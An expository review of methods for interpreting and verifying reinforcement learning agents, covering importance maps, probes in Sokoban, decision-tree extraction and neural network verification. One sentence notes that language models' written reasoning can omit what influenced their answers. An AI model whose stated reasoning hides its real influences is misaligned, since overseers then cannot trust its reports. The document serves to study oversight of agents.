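Suppose the network scores the actions "up", "down" and "stay" at 2.0, 0.5 and 0, and blurring the ball changes these scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 0. The importance of that spot is ½ × (1² + 1² + 0²) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes only the first score, from 2.0 to 1.9, its importance is 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered pictures for an 80 × 80 pixel screen, and coloured the important spots.

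Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary recordings, they thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. According to the maps, the agent's actions before the shot depended on little except the position of its own paddle, not even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the opponent and the ball are completely predictable. Playing the agent against a different opponent would test this conclusion.

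The researchers also tested the method on a fault they had created. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that gave away the action a strong agent would choose, and trained networks to copy that agent. Control networks saw random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the importance maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested.

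They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. Eleven chose the control agent after watching ordinary videos, and 18 after seeing the maps. Maps can therefore expose an unwanted cue that appears in a separate part of the screen. They are less reliable when the cue is an ordinary part of the game, and they misled viewers about the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle.

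In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that several weak agents were not tracking the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to look at the reward, where they noticed a likely cause. The agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Testing what the maps suggest

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used importance maps, drawing on 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. In 40 of the claims, the researchers had used a map to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were so vague that no experiment could have refuted them, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

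Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations in versions of Atari games that let them move objects and change the game's state. The first concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight the tunnel, so viewers conclude that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the map reflected a general idea of a tunnel, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

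In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen, often as strongly as the player's figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to decide where to go next. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or by replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting of the score stayed nearly the same. The agent did depend on the displayed score, but the maps did not show how changing the score would affect its behaviour.

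The third explanation was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up on the importance map as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this impression, and moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed the map.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that importance maps are useful for exploratory analysis but do not on their own explain behaviour. They recommend that researchers state which object the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should result, and then change the game to test the claim. Their Breakout test measured the map, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may still aim at tunnels, but the highlighting is not good evidence that it does.

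Importance maps are made by blurring spots in the game's picture, which produces images the game would never show. The network's response to these images may not match its response to real changes in the game. Each map also covers only one choice of action, while the behaviour that interests a modeller usually extends over many steps.

Huber and colleagues added importance maps to half of their Ms. Pac-Man summaries and found no significant improvement overall. The maps may have helped people describe strategies in their own words, but only when the summary showed well-chosen moments. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers.

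The prey's input is a list of sensor readings, so a modeller can make an importance map without blurring. Replacing each reading that registers the predator with "nothing there" would show how much the predator affects the next action. If the prey's scores hardly change, the modeller would have reason to doubt that the prey evade the predator, and could check by removing the predator from the simulation and comparing the prey's paths.

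### Probing and changing internal signals

Researchers can also look for information inside the network by training a probe, a small classifier, after the agent's own training has ended. The probe uses some of the network's internal signals to predict a fact, such as whether a predator is nearby. A successful probe shows that the signals contain this information, but the network may not use it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that researchers need an intervention to show that behaviour depends on the information.

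In activation patching, researchers copy an internal signal from one run into another and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Related methods set a signal to zero or add a chosen pattern to it.

The most detailed work of this kind on a reinforcement learning agent concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 board had learned to plan, even though its designers had not given it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

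The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers which direction the agent would next enter each square from, and which direction it would next push a box off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the game. Each of the simplest probes has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to work out much by itself, yet these probes did far better than probes given only the board.

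When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved if the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, as one would expect if the network used the extra time to plan.

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short and a long way to the goal. In half of them the choice concerned the agent's own route, and in the other half the route along which it pushed a box. The agent normally takes the short way. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the signals for squares on the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

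g′ = g + w

Here g is the set of 32 numbers for one square, and w is the set of 32 weights the probe uses to recognise the chosen answer. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long way. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with patterns from untrained, random probes. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe pattern | Agent's own route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
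|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns also sometimes sent the agent the long way, so any disturbance can have some effect. But the probe patterns worked much more often, and they changed the behaviour in the direction the explanation predicted. This is far stronger evidence than a recording in which the agent seems to follow a plan.

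### How the Sokoban network plans

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how that network builds its plan. The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each a grid with one number for every square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of several directions.

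The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its weights then extend these marks step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it, so that another path can replace it. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

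Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

Changing the channels could also make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases with the box channels and 53.2 per cent with the agent channels, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for earlier probes. The probes had also picked up channels that were only correlated with the plan. The figure for the agent channels is lower because they affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box.

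The account also led to predictions about unfamiliar situations. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend the paths by 1.4. They also found that the path channels do not represent the length of a route, even though the agent loses 0.1 points of reward with every step. The network takes whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest. Knowing this, they could make the agent take the longer of two routes. A tester who knew only the reward and the agent's success rate would have had little reason to look for such a case.

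The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks that they had trained separately. An explanation of one network may not apply to another, but finding the mechanisms again makes it much more likely that the explanation describes what this kind of training usually produces.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as only partly understood, and they found no clear pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. A tester would still have to run the agent to find out which levels it fails.

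Sokoban is also a favourable case. The network's signals have the same layout as the board, so a researcher can read a path channel like a picture. The 128 units in each layer of the prey's network have no such layout. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for, because playing Sokoban well requires planning routes. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

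A modeller could try the same approach on the prey, using a probe that predicts whether a prey agent will be behind a barrier ten steps later. If the probe succeeded, adding its pattern to the network's signals should send the prey behind barriers even with no predator in view.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose using such methods on groups of agents, for example to find agents with similar roles or interpret the messages they exchange. They report that little work of this kind exists. They also note that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare theirs with, and call for reliable measures and standard procedures for judging explanations.

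### Explanations in words

A language model can turn observations of an agent into a written explanation, but it may describe what a typical agent would do instead of what this one does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated search for disaster victims. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble, while others cleared it as soon as they found it. GPT-4, by now an old model, received either examples of the agent's past actions or a short list of conditions from a decision tree that imitated the agent.

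The hardest cases were situations in which both strategies call for the same action. For the agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 18 of 20 such cases when it had the conditions, and in none when it had only the examples. Without the conditions, it described the agent as trying to clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as possible. Zhang and colleagues could mark these answers because they had written the agents' strategies by hand, whereas nobody would have had the correct answers for a trained policy.

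In a study with 29 people, the explanations based on the decision tree helped participants predict the agent's next action about as well as a human expert's explanations did. But participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway, because it might have been true of a different agent. A reader's approval is therefore poor evidence that a written explanation is correct.

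Language models trained by reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning only partly explains their behaviour because it can leave out things that influenced the answer.

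## Converting a trained network into readable rules

A modeller can also try to make the learned behaviour readable by fitting rules that choose the same actions as the network. The rules usually form a decision tree. Each path from the first question to an action at the end, called a leaf, is a condition-action rule. Every situation leads to exactly one leaf, so the rules cannot conflict or leave a case uncovered. It is difficult to make the tree act like the network while keeping it small enough to read.

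### Copying the network's actions

A straightforward way to convert a network into readable rules is to record the situations it meets and the actions it chooses, then fit a decision tree to them. If the prey's network keeps to the edge of the surface, the recordings will contain almost no situations from the centre. The tree will copy most movements correctly, but eventually it will make a wrong turn and send the prey inwards. With almost no examples from there, its next actions will be close to guesses, and each wrong one can take the prey further from the recorded situations.

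An older method called DAgger avoids this by letting the tree act and recording what the network would have done in its place. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed it into VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the network several times and record each situation together with the network's action.
2. Give each situation a weight according to how much a wrong action there could cost, and draw a new sample in which situations with high weights appear more often.
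3. Fit a tree to this sample.
4. Run the tree. In every situation it reaches, record the action the network would have chosen, whatever the tree did.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in a separate check.

For the game of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues later fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, policies fitted only to the network's own runs did worse than those fitted with DAgger.

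The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of situations in which the tree chooses the same action as the network. Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why VIPER does not simply maximise fidelity. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize worth 300, and the right end holds a prize worth 299.5. The network walks left and takes the door. A tree that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns 299.5 despite disagreeing with the network almost everywhere.

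VIPER therefore weights each situation s by

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects from its own choice and the minimum is the return from the worst action available. For a network that always takes its highest-rated action, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select moments for people to watch. In Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967.

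The advantage of weighting may not be general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played Pong about equally well. They suggest that the discrepancy may be due to their different type of tree or the quality of the network's value estimates. Bastani and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the weighted method can lose, but the proof requires a kind of fitting that decision trees do not allow, so weighting is only a heuristic for trees.

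The weighting can also hide a fault. In the table of invented values for a simplified prey agent, the weight is 0.33 for a predator in the open but 0.14 for a predator with a barrier nearby. Suppose all four situations are equally common and the tree may contain only one question. The best question is whether a predator is in view. If there is none, the agent forages. If there is one, the agent runs in the open but keeps foraging near a barrier. The tree has a single leaf for both predator cases, and running has the greater weight, so the extracted rule is "if a predator is in view, run; otherwise forage", which leaves out the foraging near a barrier.

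A reviewer would probably approve of that rule, but the agent keeps foraging beside a barrier even when the predator is in view. Adding a second question to the tree, about the barrier, would reveal this fault. A very small tree can therefore look more sensible than the policy it describes.

The real prey's network has no Q-values, and for such networks Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the action's probability instead. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.98 and the least likely 0.01, the weight is log(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. With 0.4 and 0.3, it is about 0.3. This weight measures the network's confidence, which may differ from how much harm a mistake would do. The tree also gives only one action per leaf, so a prey agent that forages 60 per cent of the time and runs 40 per cent of the time in the same situation becomes one that always forages.

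### The Pong shortcut

Extraction has nevertheless revealed a fault that people had missed in Pong, one of the most studied games in the field. Delfosse and colleagues trained two kinds of agent to play it. The deep agents received the screen image, while the concept-based agents received a list of objects, their positions, and relations between them such as distance and speed. A small network learned to use this list to choose actions, and VIPER then turned that network into a decision tree.

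On a scale from −21 to 21, the deep agents averaged 16.4 and the concept-based agents 17.2, both above a human player's 14.6. Importance maps of the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player.

The tree, however, chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. They recorded every tenth frame of a 100,000-frame run by a random player and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that lines up with the opponent is therefore almost always in line with the ball too. The paddle may be the better cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

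To test this explanation, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. In another version, the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after it returned the ball, so its position no longer revealed where the ball was.

The tree is direct evidence only about the concept-based agent it came from. The evidence about the deep agents is their failure in the altered games. A network that learned from pictures might also fail because a screen with no opponent looks unlike anything it met in training, so the motionless opponent is the fairer test. Delfosse and colleagues regard the results of both tests as grounds for distrusting the importance maps. The maps correctly showed that the agents responded to all three objects, but unlike a condition such as "if the opponent's paddle is well above mine, move up", they did not show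 how the opponent's position affected the action.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. This works because a player can win at Pong without seeing the opponent, by returning shots that are hard to reach. It would not work for the prey, which need to know where the predator is.

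Kohler and colleagues repaired the same fault without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, writes the extracted tree as a short Python program. In the program for Pong, one of the six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle. When they replaced that height with the height of the ball, the program played the original game as well as before and no longer did badly against the motionless opponent.

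They also edited a program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine should rescue divers but earns its points from shooting enemies. Adding a line at the start that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board raised the share of cases with at least one rescue from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. Both edits changed only the programs and left the faults in the networks behind them, so a modeller who wants such a repair has to use the program instead of the network.

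### Choosing the inputs

A decision tree can refer only to the inputs it receives. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted with VIPER used the ball's position and velocity and the movements of the agent's own paddle, but nothing about the opponent. The network it imitated saw the whole screen. If that network relied on the opponent's paddle, the tree could not have shown it. The ball's height would have predicted the network's actions almost as well in ordinary play, so the tree would have looked like a policy based on the ball.

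Inputs can also be too basic. Suppose a tree must determine whether the ball is above the paddle, but each test can use only one of the two heights. The playing field is about 160 pixels high. To be accurate to within 10 pixels, the tree needs 15 tests to sort the ball into one of 16 bands, plus one test of the paddle's height for each band, or 31 in all. If the difference between the heights is itself an input, one test is enough. Kohler and colleagues' 2024 method supplies such differences automatically, and without them none of their trees came close to the networks' performance on the Atari games. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects, their trees got worse in six of nine games, while agents that kept their networks got noticeably worse in only one, since a network can compute distances itself.

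Automatically generated differences between variables can produce strange rules, however. Kohler and colleagues also tried INTERPRETER on a hand-written policy for fertilising maize, which applies 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after sowing, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. The extracted program always chose the same amount as the original policy, so its fidelity was 100 per cent. But one of its tests subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the weight of the grain, which makes the program harder to understand than the original three dates.

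### Fidelity over a whole run

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, give the most detailed account of how inputs, size and fidelity are related. They trained simulated drones to find and capture three targets on a grid of 20 × 20 cells. The drones exchange messages, each chosen from a set of 128. Farooq and Iqbal then fitted a tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions and measured fidelity on 20,000 others. They describe no repeated correction of the kind VIPER uses. For a team of five drones, the results were:

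| Inputs to the tree | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 78.2 |
| With spatial features added, such as distance to the nearest target | 89.4 |
| With communication features added, such as the messages received | 94.7 |
| With task features added, such as the time remaining | 97.9 |

Part of the gain probably comes from the messages, which the networks received but the raw observations lacked. The rest comes from putting the same information into a form that suits a tree. Someone had to design 50 features by hand, and a modeller who does not know what an agent responds to may leave out the important one.

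The structure of the network's inputs also affected fidelity. In two other designs, the drones sent lists of continuous numbers instead of fixed messages. These designs completed the task nearly as often, but their trees reached only 86.3 and 84.7 per cent fidelity.

A fidelity of 97.9 per cent sounds almost perfect, but an episode can last 200 steps. If disagreements were independent of each other, the probability that a drone's tree and its network agree throughout would be

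0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014

The chance of at least one disagreement between the tree and the network would be 98.6 per cent, with about four disagreements on average. Enlarging the tree hardly helps. Increasing its depth from 15 questions to 20 raised the number of decision nodes from about 1,800 to about 4,200 and fidelity to 98.3 per cent, which still gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one disagreement. An even chance of complete agreement would require fidelity of about 99.65 per cent.

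These figures are only a rough guide because disagreements are not independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68 per cent of disagreements occurred in crowded places, where a drone had at least three others within communication range. If disagreements cluster in a few episodes, more of the others will have none. But the first disagreement can take the drones somewhere the network would not have taken them, and a fidelity measured on recordings of the network does not apply there.

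The effect of a disagreement may also range from nothing to a crash. Farooq and Iqbal say their trees reproduce the collision rate well because only 7 per cent of disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. But this figure is a share of all disagreements, not the rate at which they occur near other drones. If drones spend 2 per cent of their time that close together, the tree would disagree with the network in about 7 per cent of those situations, more than three times its average rate.

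### Checking the original networks

Farooq and Iqbal extracted the trees to verify them with a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in a simplified model of the system. The five-drone team satisfied 16 of the 18 properties they specified. The estimated probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. However, the team captured all the targets in only 43.8 per cent of episodes, when at least 50 per cent was required, and the drones did not divide up their roles as clearly as required.

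These results concern the trees. To transfer them to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal first derived a bound for the worst case:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + T × ε

Here p is the probability of the unwanted event, T is the length of the episode and ε is the rate of disagreement. The bound assumes that any disagreement could lead straight to a collision. With Farooq and Iqbal's figures, it is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. As they point out, this rules out nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. To keep the bound below the 1 per cent limit, the tree could disagree with the network at most once in about 28,600 decisions.

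When the original networks were run in 10,000 simulated episodes, collisions occurred in 0.2 per cent of them, close to the 0.3 per cent calculated from the trees. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2 per cent of episodes, which was 4.4 percentage points more than the estimate from the trees but still too few.

This is good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide under the conditions of the simulation. It is not a proof, because 10,000 episodes cover only a small part of what could happen, and all of them began with the drones at random positions. Farooq and Iqbal say that their results do not cover other starts, such as drones bunched together. The figure of 0.2 per cent comes entirely from running the networks, so it does not depend on the trees. The trees add a description that people can examine and a model that a checker can handle.

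Even for the trees, the estimate of 0.3 per cent is approximate, because the model checker examined two drones at a time and represented the others by random movements, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in this step could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to an estimate of 0.41 per cent. The total would be 2.09 per cent, about twice the limit, although they call the result well below it. They do not claim that their estimates are guaranteed upper bounds, and they propose ways to obtain such bounds.

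*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents and fits their decision trees in coordination. This suits agents that must cooperate, because a tree that accurately copies one agent's network may still perform badly if its partners' trees act differently from the networks they replaced.

### Using the rules instead of the network

The tree's fidelity to the network matters only while the network controls the agents. If the tree controls them instead, a modeller can check the tree directly.

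Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to convert a network trained on a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, into a decision tree of 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a verification program found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The tree was small enough for them to examine this case by hand, find a region where it took a clearly bad action, and add a node to correct it. The conversion had introduced this mistake, since the original network did not make it, but they had no way of knowing whether the network made others.

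A modeller could also skip the network and train a tree by reward from the start, but this used to work badly. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tried an existing method on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, and after 200,000 runs its tree scored about 104 out of 200 points. A three-node tree extracted from a network scored all 200, so a good small tree existed that training by reward had not found. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues listed several later methods that learn programs, trees or logical rules. They reported that the earlier ones worked only on toy problems built for the purpose, and that others need carefully designed building blocks.

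Direct training has since improved. SYMPOL, published in 2025, trains a decision tree with PPO, the algorithm that trained the prey. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, selected three SYMPOL policies and three VIPER trees that scored at least 490 out of 500 on Cart Pole. They tried to prove that each would keep the pole up and the cart within bounds for 200 steps. They could not do so for any of the six, and the proof for one reached only 27 steps.

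A proof can fail even when the policy is safe, because the method considers slightly more situations than can really occur. But König and colleagues found actual runs that ended in failure for two of the VIPER trees, despite their explicit rules and almost perfect scores. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting situations. A test of 1,000 random runs would have had roughly a one in 8,000 chance of exposing that failure.

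VESPA uses such failures to improve a tree:

1. Try to prove that the tree is safe from every permitted start.
2. If the proof fails, work backwards from the failure to the situations that led to it.
3. Continue training the tree, with half of the episodes starting from those situations.
4. Repeat the proof with the new tree.

König and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the initial trees could be proved to reach the goal in time from every starting situation. After at most five rounds, VESPA had produced a tree that could be proved to do so in 53 of 60 attempts. The same procedure succeeded in 46 when it used ordinary starting situations instead of the failures, so most of the improvement came from further training and repeated checking, and a smaller part came from using the failures. On Cart Pole, the average number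 of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423.

VESPA needs an exact mathematical description of the environment. In principle, a modeller has this for a simulation, but a description of hundreds of interacting agents would be far larger than one of a cart and a pole. Each round of training also changes the tree, so anyone who had read the previous version would have to read the new one.

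### How much people can read

Most researchers judge readability by counting the nodes or leaves of a tree. Kohler and colleagues (2025) argue that this mixes up two tasks, following a single decision and reading the whole policy. In a tree with 1,800 questions and a depth of 15, following one decision takes at most 15 steps, while reading the whole policy means going through all 1,800 questions.

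One proposal estimates the effort of following a decision by the time a computer needs to choose one action, and the effort of reading the whole policy by the size of its program in bytes. Every policy is first rewritten as plain Python code that carries out one operation after another. Without this "unfolding", fast library routines hide most of the computation, and policies of very different sizes get almost the same result.

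Trees were easier to read than networks by the first measure, but a small network could be easier to read than a tree by the second. A network with two inputs, two layers of four units and three actions has only 47 weights and biases, and takes up less space than a tree with a hundred questions. The best compromise between readability and reward also varied by task, with a small network best for landing a spacecraft and a tree best for Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

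These measures make comparisons easy and repeatable, and their results agree with several earlier studies of human readers. But they don't reflect what the conditions mean. The fertiliser program is short and quick to run, but it is still baffling because it subtracts days from nitrogen. In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate policies for Pong, and INTERPRETER's programs were rated highest. Ratings show which policy people find clearer, but not whether they can predict what it will do or spot its faults.

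If a tree is too large, a modeller can prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compared several ways of pruning them. The most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-used nodes, runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the reward has not fallen too far. It reduced a tree for Cart Pole from eight leaves to six without loss.

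On a harder task, landing a spacecraft with continuous engine control, the results were uneven:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126 and achieved 78 per cent of the network's reward. The deviations are so large, though, that the ranking of the smaller trees may be partly due to chance.

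Pruning by reward is reasonable if the tree will replace the network, but risky if the tree is meant to explain it, because the check preserves the score and not the behaviour. Rarely used branches are removed first, and they may describe exactly the unusual situations that a validator wants to know about. For the same reason, a tree that scores higher than the network can still describe it badly. In another version of the landing task, the extracted tree averaged 233 points and the network only 149, so the tree cannot have been an accurate description of the network. On two simulated robots, however, the trees earned only 56 and 46 per cent of the networks' reward before any pruning.

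None of this work establishes how many rules a policy can have before people can no longer inspect it. Ringer and Tokic say that the number of leaves is only a stand-in and that studies with readers are still needed. The limit also depends on why someone is reading the rules. Someone investigating one crash can follow 15 questions through a tree of any size, but someone looking for an unknown fault has to read every branch. For the five drones, that means about 9,000 rules with up to 15 conditions each. XCON became hard to change with fewer rules, even though its engineers could ask a colleague what a rule was for.

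Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the parts of a tree that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. This makes the work manageable, but the auditor has to decide beforehand that collisions are the danger. Even with the smallest tree, a reader may not be able to tell what the policy will achieve. The three-node tree for Cart Pole has one question and two actions, so it is easy to memorise, but a reader cannot tell whether the pole will stay up without working through the physics of the cart.

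Olmez and colleagues could test whether their prey hide by extracting a decision tree from the trained network. They would give the tree inputs such as the distance to the predator and the direction of the nearest barrier, and fit it to situations that arise when the tree controls the prey as well as when the network does. If the prey have learned to hide, a fairly small tree should contain a rule that sends them behind a barrier when the predator is near. A tree with high fidelity and no such rule would be evidence against hiding, provided that its fidelity is also high during encounters with the predator, which make up only a small part of a run.

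## Proving properties of a learned policy

A decision tree extracted from the prey's network would show what the network does in most situations. A proof can show what it does in every situation of a certain kind, including untested ones. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, works directly on the network's weights, so people don't have to understand the weights, but they do have to specify exactly what the verifier should prove.

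### One decision at a time

The simplest proofs concern a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the task with three things: the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if

f(x) ∈ Y for at least one x in X

The verifier has to find such an input or show that none exists.

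Their example is a robot that finds its way with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The network scores three actions, y₀ for moving forward, y₁ for turning left and y₂ for turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. It must never move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, so Y contains all outputs in which y₀ is the highest score. X contains the sensor readings for an obstacle directly ahead, and all readings that differ from them by no more than the sensor's error. If the forward reading is 0.30 metres and may be wrong by 0.05, X includes every forward reading from 0.25 to 0.35, and similar ranges for the other readings. Tests can only sample these inputs, because there are infinitely many.

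The prey need a slightly different property, because their policy picks each action at random according to its probability. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so no such network can satisfy "never moves forward". A modeller could instead require that the probability of moving forward stays below 1 per cent. This is guaranteed if the score for moving forward is always at least 4.6 below the highest score, which a verifier can check.

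### Bounds and splitting

A very small network is enough to show how a verifier works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2. Because this range extends beyond 1.5, it neither proves nor disproves the property.

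The upper bound is too high because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. h₁ reaches 1 only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The true maximum of y is 1. A range that contains every possible output, and perhaps some impossible ones, is called an over-approximation. The property holds if this range lies entirely outside Y, but if the range lies partly inside, the verifier can't determine from it whether a real input can produce a forbidden output.

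It can then split the inputs into smaller sets and calculate a bound for each:

| Range of x₁ | Highest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Every input belongs to one of the two halves, so y never exceeds 1.5 and the proof is complete. Splitting x₁ into k equal pieces gives a bound of 1 + 1/k, so proving the stricter property y ≤ 1.1 takes ten pieces. No number of pieces can prove y ≤ 1, although that is also true.

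A verifier can also split the problem into cases by whether each hidden unit is on or off. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The same bound holds when x₁ is less than x₂, so the two cases together give the exact maximum of 1.

Both kinds of splitting become impractical in the worst case. Halving each of 50 sensor readings once produces 2⁵⁰ pieces, about 10¹⁵, and a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking such properties is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers reduce the number of splits by using tighter bounds, which account for how the units depend on the same inputs, and by splitting only where the answer is still unknown.

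### Collision avoidance for aircraft

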